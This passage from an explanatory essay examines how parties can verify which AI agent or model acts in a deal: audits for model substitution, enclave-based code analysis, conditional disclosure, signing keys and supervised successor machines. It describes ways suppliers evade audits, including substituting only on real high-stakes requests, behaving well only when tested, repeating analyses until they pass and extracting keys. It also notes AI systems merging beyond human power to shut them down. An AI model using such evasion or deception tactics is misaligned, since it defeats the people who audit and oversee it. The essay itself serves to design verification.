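The auditor recomputes these totals and measures the gap between the highest total and the total for the token the provider reported. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model scores an even split at 1.2 and a hard offer at 0.8. If the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are 1.3 and 1.7, so the model should make the hard offer. If the provider reports the even split, the gap is 0.4. Rounding can easily reverse two totals that differ by 0.001, but it is much less likely to reverse two that differ by 0.4.

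In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. But if each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, an honest 100-token answer would still contain at least one mismatch 87% of the time. The auditor therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the gaps from trusted machines.

Given 300 tokens from an honest provider and 300 from one that had rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, this test would rank the second batch as more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time (an AUC above 0.999). It was less reliable for small changes when honest providers used different hardware. For one Qwen model run on a mix of two accelerator types, it had trouble telling a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. An auditor who accepts more kinds of hardware has to tolerate larger discrepancies, and a dishonest supplier can exploit that tolerance.

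The same researchers also tested compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values, which detected 4-bit rounding equally well from just two tokens. But these fingerprints don't show that the model chose the text. A supplier could write any message, run the committed model over it and send the resulting fingerprint, and the fingerprint would pass.

### How many substitutions would an audit catch?

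Suppose the auditor chooses each answer for a rerun at random with probability a, and the supplier cannot tell which answers it will choose. If the supplier substitutes another model in k answers and the auditor recognises every substitution it examines, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

With a = 5%, this gives:

| Substituted answers | Probability of catching at least one |
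|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 35 | 83% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 90 | 99% |

If the auditor recognises only half of the substitutions it examines, the probability of catching at least one of 50 substitutions falls from 92% to 72%. Rerunning answers is still useful against a supplier that routinely replaces its model to save money, and the auditor can rerun more than 5% of them if necessary.

But Bobble has to deceive Alice only once. If its assistant sends one instruction that empties her account, an audit of 5% has a 95% chance of missing it, and even if the audit catches it, the money is already gone. With a 5% chance of discovery, deterring the theft would take a fine of $125,000/0.05, or $2.5 million, to protect an account of $100,000.

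Alice could instead ask for a rerun of that one instruction before anyone carries it out, using a seed that both sides helped choose. This would audit every answer that matters. The auditor would catch Bobble if the reported instruction were far from the committed model's output, but might miss a swap between two nearly tied instructions.

### Tests through an ordinary interface

A buyer often has neither the model's weights nor a cooperative supplier, and can only send requests and read the replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this situation. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects many replies from each. One of the paper's similarity measures counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. If the service uses the right model, its replies should resemble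 the trusted copy's as closely, on average, as replies from the same source resemble each other.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave replies statistically incompatible with the developer's published weights. The test doesn't reveal the cause, which could be a smaller model, rounded weights or a software error. Karvonen and colleagues mention an honest error in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

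Later audits covered resellers, who have a financial reason to advertise an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the equality test to eight model configurations from three unofficial resellers. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from the official models on both competition mathematics problems and difficult science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test compares only the sampled answers.

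*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, since models differ in which obscure facts they can recall. Across 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. The detection result is strong for wholesale substitution, but 16 comparisons are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 17%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 16 comparisons.

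*One Token Is Enough* tries to make such tests cheaper by asking trivial questions with one-token answers and comparing how often each answer occurs. It also cites earlier evidence that simple output tests are brittle because commercial services vary for harmless reasons. A test lenient enough to avoid flagging honest suppliers would miss some substitutions.

A substitute agent is much harder to detect if the supplier uses it for only some requests. Suppose the right agent makes a hard offer 40% of the time and the substitute 90% of the time. If the supplier always uses the substitute, about ten answers from each side give the buyer an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the supplier uses it for one request in ten, hard offers rise only from 40% to 45%, and the buyer needs about 1,500 answers from each side for the same reliability.

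*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) deals with this kind of partial substitution. Its method runs a small trial to predict how hard the audit will be, then reuses the trial's replies to estimate what share of requests the supplier diverts to another model. This estimate covers many requests together, so it does not show which model answered a particular one.

A supplier might also recognise the test and send only test requests to the right model, much as an agent might behave well only in a sandbox. One defence is to keep the test secret. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a trusted auditor uses secret material to recognise the model from the reasoning summaries that users normally see. Secrecy makes the test harder to prepare for, but it does not help if the supplier substitutes another model only when a request is obviously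 real, such as one that moves a large sum of money.

### Evidence about one later action

Suppose Bobble has answered Alice's questions for a year, and she has checked some of the answers. If Bobble substituted another model at random and her checks always detected it, 14 checked answers with no mismatch would let her rule out, with 95% confidence, a substitution rate above 20%, the most she can tolerate in the trust game. But Bobble can choose when to substitute, and it has a strong incentive to use the right model until it can take her savings. Even 10,000 checked answers would therefore give her little evidence about which model will produce the answer that moves the money.

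Alice therefore needs a proof for that specific instruction, and should check the proof before the instruction takes effect. The proof must cover the assistant's prompt and stored memory as well as the weights. If Bobble can add a secret prompt to x, it can tell the committed model to empty the account and then truthfully prove that the model gave the instruction. In Song's design, the provider commits to its hidden prompts along with the weights. Bobble would also have to commit to the assistant's stored memory, and the prompt and memory would have to match those Alice used in her simulation.

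## Can an agent be simulated and verified without revealing its code?

Alice can check that an instruction came from the same prompt and memory she simulated only if Bobble gave them to her, and Bobble may have good reasons to refuse. Its prompt and trained weights may be its most valuable property, and a client with a copy could use them without paying or sell them to a competitor. Anyone who has the code can also search it for inputs that make the agent misbehave, then try them on the live agent. In a negotiation, the other side may use the simulation to get a better deal. For example, a buyer who discovers that a supplier's agent accepts any price from 40 upwards will offer 40.

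Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can conflict with privacy and trade secrets. They also prove that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the option to simulate can never help the simulated player.

### How much can an owner safely reveal?

In their startup example, simulation leaves both sides worse off, because the partner won't join if the proposer can cheaply learn her password. The payoffs below take refusing to join as worth 0 to each player:

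| | Proposer | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| She joins and he leaves her savings alone | 100 | 100 |
| He guesses her password | 200 | −10 |
| He guesses wrong and goes to jail | −999 | 123 |
| She refuses to join | 0 | 0 |

Once she has joined, simulating her choice of password would raise his payoff from 100 to 200, so he would pay up to 100 for the simulation. Without it, he could guess the password. A guess that is right with probability p has an expected payoff of 200p − 999(1 − p), which exceeds 100 only if p is above about 92%.

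Even if he knew that the password was one of two, his guess would have only a 50% chance of being right, which is below the 92% threshold, so he would leave the money alone. She can therefore safely show him nearly everything about her agent except its final choice. In general, an owner needs to hide only what the other side could exploit, and to reveal only enough for them to trust the agent. This is why it can help to give the buyer a verdict on the code instead of the code.

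### A hostage server at the supplier's site

Car makers often buy control software from suppliers who deliver the executable but keep the source code secret. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, by Chaki, Schallhart and Veith, first published in 2007, proposes a server called the *amanat* that stays at the supplier's site and checks the source code there on the customer's behalf.

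1. The customer puts a secret signing key into the server, which then goes into a sealed room or box at the supplier's site. All its messages pass through a filter that the supplier controls.
2. The two sides agree on a compiler and a checking tool. The customer signs both, and the server refuses to run any others.
3. Before it receives any source code, the server draws the random values it will need for its signatures, encrypts them and gives them to the supplier.
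4. The supplier sends the source. The server checks it, compiles it, and signs the executable together with the verdict.
5. The server returns everything to the supplier, along with the key that decrypts the random value it used.
6. If the supplier is satisfied, it forwards the executable, the verdict and the signed certificate to the customer.

The customer checks the signature. If it is valid, the executable and the verdict came from the same source, because only the customer's server could have signed them together.

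The supplier has to make sure that the server isn't leaking the supplier's secrets. It has the source and both tools, so it can repeat the compilation and the check and compare the results. The only other place to hide information is the signature, which contains random bits. A dishonest server could choose those bits to encode the lowest price the agent accepts. Step 3 prevents this by making the server fix the bits before it sees the source. The server encrypts them because a supplier who knew them in advance might be able to forge certificates.

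Chaki and colleagues prove, without cryptographic assumptions, that the customer learns nothing beyond what the executable and the verdict reveal. The customer's guarantee is weaker because it relies on standard cryptography and on the seal. A supplier who opened the box and copied the key could certify anything, so the customer should inspect the seal before using the software.

In a later dispute, the supplier could also present a scrambled version of the source that compiles to the same executable and gets the same verdict as the original. To prevent this, the checking tool can add a hash of the original source to the verdict in the certificate.

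The protocol doesn't hide enough of a language-model agent, because the executable package would include the weights. The server could instead keep the agent, run the buyer's simulations on it, and certify the results together with a hash of the agent's files. The buyer would then know how the agent with that hash behaved, but would still need evidence that the supplier had deployed it.

### Analysis in isolated hardware

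*Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis* (Liu, Antonino and colleagues, 2021) uses a trusted execution environment instead of the sealed box. In the paper's main version, the buyer owns the machine.

1. The supplier and the buyer agree on an analysis tool, a compiler and the properties the software must have.
2. The buyer starts a program containing all three in a protected area of its machine. The program creates a signing key, and the hardware attests both the program and the key.
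3. The supplier checks the attestation against a measurement that it has computed itself. It then agrees with the program on an encryption key that the buyer cannot learn.
4. The supplier sends the encrypted source and the executable that it wants to sell.
5. The program tests the source for the agreed properties, compiles it, and compares the result with the supplier's executable.
6. The program signs a certificate containing a hash of the source, the executable and the results. The supplier passes this to the buyer, who checks the chain of signatures back to the processor's maker.

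A valid certificate shows that the executable came from the source with that hash and that this source passed the analysis, but not who wrote the source. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that the supplier also sign the hash and the executable, so that it can't later claim to have submitted something else.

Both sides have to trust the processor's maker, the compiler and the analysis tool. If the buyer owns the machine, the supplier also has to trust the buyer not to attack it. The 2025 attacks extracted secrets from a newer version of the AMD technology that Liu and colleagues used, so a buyer with physical access might be able to read the source code. If the supplier owns the machine, it might forge the certificate. A data centre that neither side controls is therefore again the better choice.

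In tests on 33 small program files, the analysis took on average 139% longer in the protected environment and used 55% more memory. The protected runs used an AMD processor and the others an Intel one, so part of the difference may come from the processors. The largest file listed was 840 kilobytes, so these results are weak evidence of how much time and memory the protection would add for a large language model.

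Some analyses are partly random, and Liu and colleagues warn that a supplier could repeat an analysis until its program passes. If the tool overlooks a fault 5% of the time, a supplier who runs it 14 times has a slightly better than even chance of getting a clean certificate. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and report only some of the results. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender could gain from hiding results, the sender never gets the full benefit of its commitment. An honest supplier therefore also has a reason to prevent repeated runs. It can let the buyer start each analysis, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or have the program number its runs so that a buyer would be suspicious of a certificate marked 14.

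Cryptography can replace some of the trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden model produced an answer. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how someone can commit to a hidden set of rules and then run them so that the players detect any departure from them.

### Inspecting a secret and then forgetting it

A verdict is enough only if the two sides know in advance what to check. Otherwise, the buyer's agent may need to read the supplier's prompt, and the supplier will want the agent to forget it if there is no deal. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the underlying paradox: buyers won't pay for information they haven't seen, but they no longer need to pay once they have seen it.

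Schlegel and Sun illustrate the remedy with a pill that erases chosen memories while others watch. In one of their stories, a spy sells a list of names. The buyers pay into escrow before they inspect the list, and if they don't want it, they must take the pill before getting their money back. Software agents could do the same by reading the secret in a trusted execution environment that deletes it unless they reach a deal.

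The ability to forget can also benefit the party that forgets. Schlegel and Sun describe a shop that meets the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers the first day, it will charge more on the second day to a customer who has already bought, so some customers don't buy on the first day. The shop charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 to a customer who bought and 0.3 to one who didn't, and earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If it can credibly forget, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average. Similarly, a supplier may let a buyer learn more about its agent if the buyer can't use that knowledge in next year's negotiation.

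*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes an inventor and an investor whose agents bargain inside protected hardware. If the agents agree, the investor gets the invention and the inventor gets the money; otherwise, the hardware deletes everything. The agent each side loads is the one that bargains, so neither side can substitute another after the inspection.

The hardware's providers might still steal a valuable enough secret. To make this harder, the inventor can split the secret so that thieves need pieces from k separate environments. If each breach has a probability p of being detected, and detection costs each provider C, the secret is safe up to a value of

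k × C × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a penalty of $1 million and a 50% chance of detection, one environment can protect a secret worth up to $1 million, and three can protect a secret worth up to $21 million. If the chance of detection is only 10%, three environments can protect a secret worth up to $1.1 million. Splitting a secret among environments also protects an agent's code less than it protects a stored document, because some machine has to reassemble the code to run it, unless the machines can compute jointly on the pieces.

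### Disclosure on condition

Schlegel and Sun suggest that two countries could avoid a war by letting their generals inspect each other's forces, negotiate and then forget what they saw. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a similar conflict without relying on forgetting. One country doubts that the other's army is strong. The other could invite inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which is in one of two places. The doubting country would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it would not attack on a guess. After an inspection, it would gain by attacking. A strong country may therefore refuse inspectors, and the two end up in a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

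Conditional disclosure solves this problem. Each player submits a device that reveals the player's secret only to devices committed to the agreed plan, such as a peaceful settlement with no surprise attack. If a player submits anything else, the others punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold it to, including all the efficient ones. The result assumes that players can withhold their secrets but can't disclose false ones.

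They also show how programs could do this by simulating one another. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which makes it slightly exploitable. If the highest payoff in the game is 100 and ε is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2 by cheating.

DiGiovanni and Clifton name two practical obstacles. An owner has to show that the shared code really governs its agent, and the other side may be able to read private information from the code. An owner could address the second obstacle by keeping the secret in a separate module. For example, a supplier could share the rule "accept any price at or above the limit" but not the file that contains the limit.

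The other proposal is to put copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but can't act outside it. The copies report only what the agents' commitments allow, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. This doesn't need a mediator to make decisions, but both sides have to trust the box. They also still have to verify that each copy matches the agent outside.

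Language-model agents may also fail to use such protection well. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models answer an investor's questions about an invention, and a judge model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.30 when the prompt described the environment as unprotected and 0.45 when the prompt described it as protected. A passing attestation raised the average only to 0.47, while a failing one cut it to 0.09. Seven models revealed more after a passing attestation, but three revealed less. The attestations were simulated, and one of the ten models also served as the judge. Still, the mixed results are a good reason to have ordinary code, rather than the model, check the attestation and decide whether to release the secret.

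### Learning the policy by asking

A buyer who never sees an agent's code may still learn how the agent behaves by simulating it many times. Suppose the supplier's agent accepts any offer at or above a secret whole number between 0 and 100. The buyer tries 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Seven simulations are enough to find the number, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 cases. A buyer may need only one such number to exploit a language-model agent, even though nobody could learn the agent's whole policy this way.

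The simplest defence is to limit the number of simulations. After three simulations, the buyer in this example would still have about 13 possible numbers left. But a strict limit also prevents the buyer from establishing that the agent is safe. After 300 runs without a harsh demand, a buyer can be 95% confident that the agent makes such demands less than about 1% of the time. After 20 such runs, the buyer can rule out only rates above about 14%.

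The supplier can avoid most of this conflict by limiting what the buyer learns from the runs instead of the number of runs. A trusted server could run 300 negotiations and report only whether the agent ever demanded more than 55. The buyer would learn whether the agent demands too much, but not the least it would accept. The two sides should fix the questions before the server loads the agent. Otherwise the buyer could choose each question based on the previous answer and search for that minimum as before.

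Limiting the number of simulations doesn't work if the buyer has its own copy of the agent, since it can run the copy as often as it likes. Schlegel and Sun mention *one-time programs*, which run exactly once and then delete their secrets. In practice, these need trusted execution environments, and the hardware must stop the machine's owner from restoring an earlier copy. The supplier also has to count simulations by all buyers together, because they could share their results. Even then, every real negotiation reveals a little more about the agent.

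A fee for each simulation is more flexible than a fixed limit. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which both players can profit only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive. The simulator can't protect itself if simulation is too expensive, and the simulated player can't profit if it is free.

The supplier can also choose a policy it doesn't mind revealing. In another of their games, simulation that takes few resources can benefit only the simulated player. Without simulation, the simulator gets 2 and the simulated player gets 1. With simulation, being predictable lets the simulated player commit to a different action, which reverses the payoffs. Similarly, a supplier whose agent refuses anything below 50 can let buyers simulate it as often as they like, because a buyer who discovers the limit still has to offer 50. But the buyer has no reason to respect that limit unless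 it knows the supplier will deploy the same agent.

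## How can the verified program be made the one that acts?

However a supplier shows or certifies its agent, it must still show that this agent is the one acting in the deal. *Proof of Collusion*, an essay about how AI systems might use cryptography to make binding agreements, describes agents that prove facts about their own decision-making without revealing their code. In an exchange printed in the essay, Nisan Stiennon objected that this lets an agent A1 prove only that it possesses an agent A2 with certain properties, whereas cooperation also requires a proof that A1 and A2 are the same. A1 could create a cooperative A2, produce valid proofs about it, and then ignore A2 and do something else.

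In Stiennon's example, an AI writes a program called DUPOC that cooperates if and only if the other side does. It presents DUPOC as its own source code, the other side cooperates, and the AI defects. Everything it proved about DUPOC is true, but DUPOC never controlled what the AI did.

Stiennon thought that A1 could prove it was A2 with a combination of secure enclaves (trusted execution environments), secure boot (which lets a machine start only approved software), audits of chip factories, and checkable proofs about chip designs. Together these would give much better evidence of what a particular machine runs. But Bobble could run the cooperative assistant on one machine, which passes every audit, and send the order that empties Alice's account from another. The audits would have to cover every machine from which Bobble could act, or something would have to stop the second machine's order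 from taking effect.

### Proving that no other program is running

Evidence that one program is running doesn't show that it is the only one. Suppose Alice can inspect the logs of Bobble's machine whenever she likes, and they always match the code she was shown and everything the assistant has done. She can be fairly confident that the assistant is running, but she still knows nothing about Bobble's other machines.

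One proposed remedy is to leave Bobble no computing power to run anything but the verified assistant. Suppose Bobble has 100 accelerators and the assistant needs 20. Alice could keep the other 80 busy with puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding an input whose hash starts with a given number of zeros. If the solutions arrive on time, Bobble should have no capacity left for a second agent.

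This works only if Alice knows that Bobble has only 100 accelerators. For a large company, she would need something like the monitoring that some researchers have suggested for halting AI development, in which inspectors track chips from the factory and visit registered data centres. Bobble might also solve the puzzles more efficiently than she expects. If a better algorithm lets 60 accelerators do the work of 80, Bobble could run a second assistant on the other 20. Alice could insist on standard hardware, but that wouldn't rule out a better algorithm.

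The puzzles also waste electricity and leave Bobble without computing power to protect itself. The person who suggested them therefore thought they would be useful only during short, important negotiations, or where a powerful party keeps a weaker one busy and protects it in return. More fundamentally, cheating may need hardly any computing power. Bobble needs a large model to manage savings well, but a phone could order a transfer of the whole balance. At best, the puzzles prevent Bobble from running a second agent as sophisticated as the first.

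A timed test aims only to show that a program is running directly on a particular processor and not inside a simulation that Bobble controls. Alice writes a program that takes 10 seconds to unpack itself on that processor and then creates a secret key. If the fastest simulation would take 20 seconds and the reply arrives after 10.5 seconds, the program probably ran on the real chip. The test could replace the maker's certificate in remote attestation, but Alice would need to know the chip in great detail and be sure that Bobble had no faster way to simulate it. She also couldn't learn anything about a second machine from the test.

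### Building a successor under supervision

It may be easier to watch a new machine being built than to find out what an existing one runs. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, made this observation about AI systems that want to cooperate. The following year, Dai reported a proposal by Tim Freeman that uses it as a method of proof. Suppose agent A wants to convince agent B that it runs program S:

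1. A and B both watch the construction of a new machine and see that it will run S.
2. A hands over all its resources to the new machine.
3. A shuts down.

B then deals with the successor, S, whose code it saw being installed. A has given S control of everything A could have used to act, so A doesn't have to prove that it was running S all along. The proposal therefore avoids Stiennon's objection.

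B still has to check that A didn't tamper with the parts beforehand. One way is a procedure cryptographers call cut and choose. The two sides build several identical machines, B picks all but one at random and takes them apart, and the remaining one becomes the successor. If A has altered one machine out of n, the altered machine escapes inspection with probability 1/n. In the trust game, with no penalty for getting caught, altering one machine would earn Bobble 150/n on average, while being honest earns 25. The two are equal with six machines, and with seven Bobble does better by being honest. But this only works if B can recognise an altered machine when it takes one apart, which is hard with modern chips.

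### One successor for both sides

Dai extended Freeman's idea to a joint successor. A and B agree on a program, watch one machine being built to run it, give that machine all their resources, and shut down.

Dai had compared this with two companies that can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each lacks information the other has. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the owners have to keep making sure that the managers serve the owners' interests. AI systems might not need this ongoing oversight, because they would build a successor that pursues a weighted average of their goals and would need to verify it only once, during construction. Dai thought this might lead a whole society of AI systems to merge into one.

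Whichever agent hands over its resources first seems to take a risk, because the other might then keep its own. Dai's solution was a fallback rule in the successor's program:

- If both hand over their resources, the successor carries out the agreed plan.
- If only A does, the successor acts exactly as A would have acted.
- If only B does, it acts exactly as B would have acted.

A therefore loses nothing by going first, provided the successor can tell whether B has followed.

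Dai also sketched a tournament version. Each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each different program it receives. Each player then chooses whether to hand over its moves to its machine. Suppose both send the program "cooperate if both players have handed over to this machine, otherwise defect", and both hand over. With Howard's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 2. A player who keeps control faces a machine that defects, and gets at most 1. Sending a different program doesn't help, because the service then builds two machines, and the other player's machine defects. A player who hands over first gets at least the 1 that mutual defection would have given.

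### Merging compared with exchanging source code

Dai conjectured that merging allows exactly the same cooperation as exchanging source code. Commenters worked this out in a simple model. In the merger version, each player submits a joint plan and a fallback strategy. If the plans are identical, the merged machine carries out the plan, and otherwise each player's fallback applies. Suppose the plan gives every player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. A player that submits anything else then gains nothing, because the other's fallback can hold it to that payoff. Tennenholtz found the same condition for programs that read each other.

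The two methods differ in how they make a random draw when a plan needs one. A merged machine can toss a coin for both players, while separate programs have to create a shared draw by adding numbers that their owners submitted, as the devices of Kalai and colleagues do. With these shared draws, both methods allow the same outcomes.

Dai also argued that agents able to read each other's code would probably all adopt the same program, and that several machines running one program can count as a single machine in several places. One critic concluded the opposite, that a merger is only another kind of enforceable promise about source code. In theory, the two views seem to differ little.

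If the programs run on separate machines instead of a single one, each has to confirm that the other is also a cooperator, and an owner may be able to cut the connection before both have done so. Suppose each program cooperates only after it receives 1,000 confirmations from the other. If an owner cuts the connection when the opponent's program has received all 1,000 and the owner's program has received only 999, the opponent's program cooperates and the owner's defects. Mixing the confirmations with dummy messages can help, because an owner who can't tell them apart has to guess when to cut the connection. The more confirmations the programs require, the less likely the guess is to be right.

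With either method, the agents still have to choose which agreement to make. Two agents that could enforce any division of 100 would still have to bargain over whether it should be 50–50 or 60–40. Dai acknowledged this and said the aim was to remove the need for courts, not bargaining.

### Hidden copies, withheld resources and the cost of supervision

Nobody can prove that a piece of software has no copies left. Bobble could shut down its original agent in front of witnesses and keep a copy on a disk elsewhere. If both sides have to shut down at the same moment, each has a reason to wait and see whether the other does. Freeman's proposal can work even if a copy survives, as long as the copy has nothing to act with, so the handover matters more than the shutdown. But a copy can still hold passwords, customer lists and the other side's secrets, and a capable agent might use these to acquire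 new resources.

Withheld resources are a more serious problem. B can count only the money in bank accounts it knows about. If A keeps a secret reserve, the handover looks complete to the successor, and the fallback rule never applies. The two sides could hand over a tenth of their resources at a time, so that neither gets far ahead of the other, but this wouldn't reveal a reserve. Some assets are also hard to transfer. A licence or contract with an outside company can't be handed over in tenths, and transferring it may require that company's consent.

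Supervision is expensive too. After paying for the simulation in the trust game, Alice can afford at most $13,000 for people to watch a machine being built, follow it until the handover and inspect its parts. That might pay for a few specialists for a short time, but not for an audit of a chip factory. If the two sides are far apart, sharing a construction site may not be feasible at any price.

A company like Bobble would not hand over everything it owns to earn $25,000 anyway. Complete handover makes more sense for AI systems whose whole future depends on getting along with each other, but even some of these may be unable to merge. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that humans can shut down or change seems unable to merge with one that they cannot. If the humans kept their power over the joint successor, they could change it after the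 other AI had given up its resources. Dai suggested that minds unable to merge could instead modify themselves to pursue a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. But if this process continued until only two groups were left, there would be no third party to verify it.

### Giving the verified program the only key

A more modest approach is to hand over only the power to take the action in question. Bobble keeps its staff, its servers and all its other programs, but only the verified program can move Alice's money.

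This relies on digital signatures. A signing key has a private half, which produces signatures, and a public half, which anyone can use to check them. For Alice's $100,000, the arrangement could work like this:

1. Alice simulates the assistant, finds that it cooperates, and approves that version by the hash of its manifest.
2. The assistant starts in a trusted execution environment at a data centre that neither side can physically reach. It creates a signing key there, and the private half never leaves. The attestation report covers both the program and the public half of the key.
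3. Alice puts her $100,000 into escrow with a bank or a smart contract. The terms are that only instructions signed with that key can move the money.
4. At the end, the escrow holder returns the $100,000 to Alice and divides the profit equally.

Bobble can still start a program that orders the transfer of the whole balance, but that program can't sign the order, so the escrow holder rejects it. Alice no longer needs to know what else Bobble is running. Bobble earns 25 if the verified assistant manages the money and 0 if it doesn't, so deploying a different program only loses Bobble money.

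The escrow holder could instead require a zero-knowledge proof that the approved program produced each instruction. Bobble would then have no key to steal, but every instruction would have to wait for its proof.

### When the key can be stolen

Suppose Bobble has a 10% chance of extracting the key from the hardware, and nobody notices if it fails. After a failed attempt, Bobble can still let the verified assistant work and collect its 25. Trying therefore earns it

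0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 25 = 37.5

on average, which is more than 25. If an attempt costs nothing and leaves no trace, Bobble should make one however small the chance of success.

Alice can still gain from trusting Bobble under these conditions. If Bobble always tries to cheat, she earns 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 100 = 12.5 on average, before she pays for the simulation and the attestation. Ignoring those costs, she comes out ahead as long as the chance of theft is below 1/5. Under free substitution, she would have nothing to gain from a Bobble that is bound to cheat, but here most attempts fail and the honest program then does its work.

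She does better if the data centre detects failed attempts and ends the deal. An attempt then earns Bobble only 0.1 × 150 = 15 on average, so it prefers honesty. If every failure is detected, theft is worth trying only if it succeeds more than one time in six. So sensors that detect tampering are useful even though they can't undo a successful theft.

Alice can also limit what the key permits. Suppose the assistant may trade only in an agreed list of funds, and may pay out no more than 20 to anyone before Alice reviews the account. If a theft ends the deal and costs Bobble its share of the profit, Bobble earns 20 by stealing and 25 by being honest. It then has no reason to substitute another program, even if Alice cannot check the match. The limit must also cover indirect payments, because the assistant could enrich Bobble by buying something from it at ten times the market price.

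If the machine breaks down and the key is lost, nobody can move the $100,000, so the account needs a rule for that case. The escrow holder could return the money to Alice after, say, 30 days without a valid instruction. This would be safer than letting Bobble keep a spare key, because the verified program would then no longer be the only one that could act. If the assistant is updated, the new version should create its own key, and Alice should simulate that version before she lets the escrow holder accept it.

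The supplier and the buyer can use the same method for their negotiation. The buyer's system accepts an offer only if it is signed with the approved agent's key. The supplier can still write harsher offers with another program, but those offers can't become contracts.

### Actions that no key controls

All this works because money in escrow can move only through an escrow holder, who can refuse to release it. Many promises concern actions that do not have to go through anyone who can block them.

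A promise to refrain from something is especially hard to enforce with a key. Suppose the supplier's agent learns the buyer's expansion plans during the negotiation, and the verified program would never disclose them. If the supplier can read what the agent receives, any of its employees can send the plans to a competitor. Isolated hardware could keep the plans from the supplier, but anyone who does learn them can repeat them without a key. A country that promises not to attack faces the same problem. Its verified program might control one missile system, but the other side would need to know that the program controlled every weapon.

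A signing key can't guarantee that an action happens. The verified program may sign an order to deliver 1,000 parts, but someone still has to load the truck, and the supplier can switch off the machine before the program signs anything. The parties can put a deposit in escrow, to be released when the goods arrive. The escrow holder then needs a reliable report of what happened at the warehouse, so the parties must also trust whoever provides it.

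Code alone cannot make a piece of data stand for a physical or legal entity, according to a message quoted by Benjegerdes (2014) in an email discussion about digital currency. For example, the verified program may have exclusive control of a digital token for a house, but that is little use to the buyer if the courts and the people living there don't treat the token as ownership.

### Agents more capable than people

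Alice can at least rely on banks and courts. In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers several very capable AI systems with no higher authority to enforce a deal, and doubts that any of the usual ways to commit would be reliable.

Even if an agent rebuilt itself under supervision so that others could read its every part, it would take a lot of work to make sure that it hadn't secretly changed something relevant in its surroundings beforehand. On a small scale, Bobble could create a worthless investment fund under another name and get it onto the list that Alice approves. The assistant she verified might then use the only key to buy that fund in good faith, and Bobble would have her money without substituting any code.

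Leskelä sees similar limits in simple automatic devices, such as the Soviet systems that could presumably order a nuclear response from sensor readings with little human involvement. Such a device is easier to understand than the agent behind it, but it can't express most of the agreements that complicated situations require, and a clever agent can still arrange the surroundings so that it can defect. Sending a delegate with different goals doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent must first convince the other side that the delegate has those goals. A delegate trained for one negotiation in view of the other side might be more credible, but carrying out the agreement would probably still involve a more general agent.

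The agents could jointly build a much more capable arbiter to judge whether each of them would keep its promises. Leskelä questions whether a large advantage in ability would be enough, since researchers still can't explain most of the behavior of a worm with 302 neurons. A reader replied that the comparison may be unfair because researchers have the map of the worm's connections but not their strengths. An arbiter that received an agent's full weights could at least run the agent, as Alice runs the assistant, but the arbiter would still need to choose the right situations to test.

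The other difficulty with an arbiter is the resources it needs to stay ahead of agents that keep improving. The agents will support it only while the extra cooperation is worth more than those resources. Leskelä suggests that they might need it mainly during an unstable early period, before they have made most of the valuable agreements. Agents could instead form a network in which they vouch for each other, which would take fewer resources. If A and C are built too differently to judge each other, but B shares many components with A and has a long history with C, then A and C can deal through B. This depends on B being honest, and agents that need such an intermediary may not have one.

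The reader who questioned the worm comparison was more optimistic about verifying neural networks. This reader argued that it is sometimes enough to verify the behaviour of one neural network, if the agent has committed itself to using that network, for example through a blockchain. This is another form of control through keys and has the same limits. The commitment could constrain the agent's payments, but not an attack that the agent can launch without the blockchain.

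Leskelä expects these obstacles to affect threats more than offers of cooperation. Most forms of verification need the other side's help, and the target of a threat has little reason to give it. A buyer who wants a deal will simulate a supplier's fair agent and set up the escrow account. But if the supplier wants to prove that its agent will refuse any price below 60, the buyer can decline to look at the code. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they suit destructive threats much better than complicated trades.
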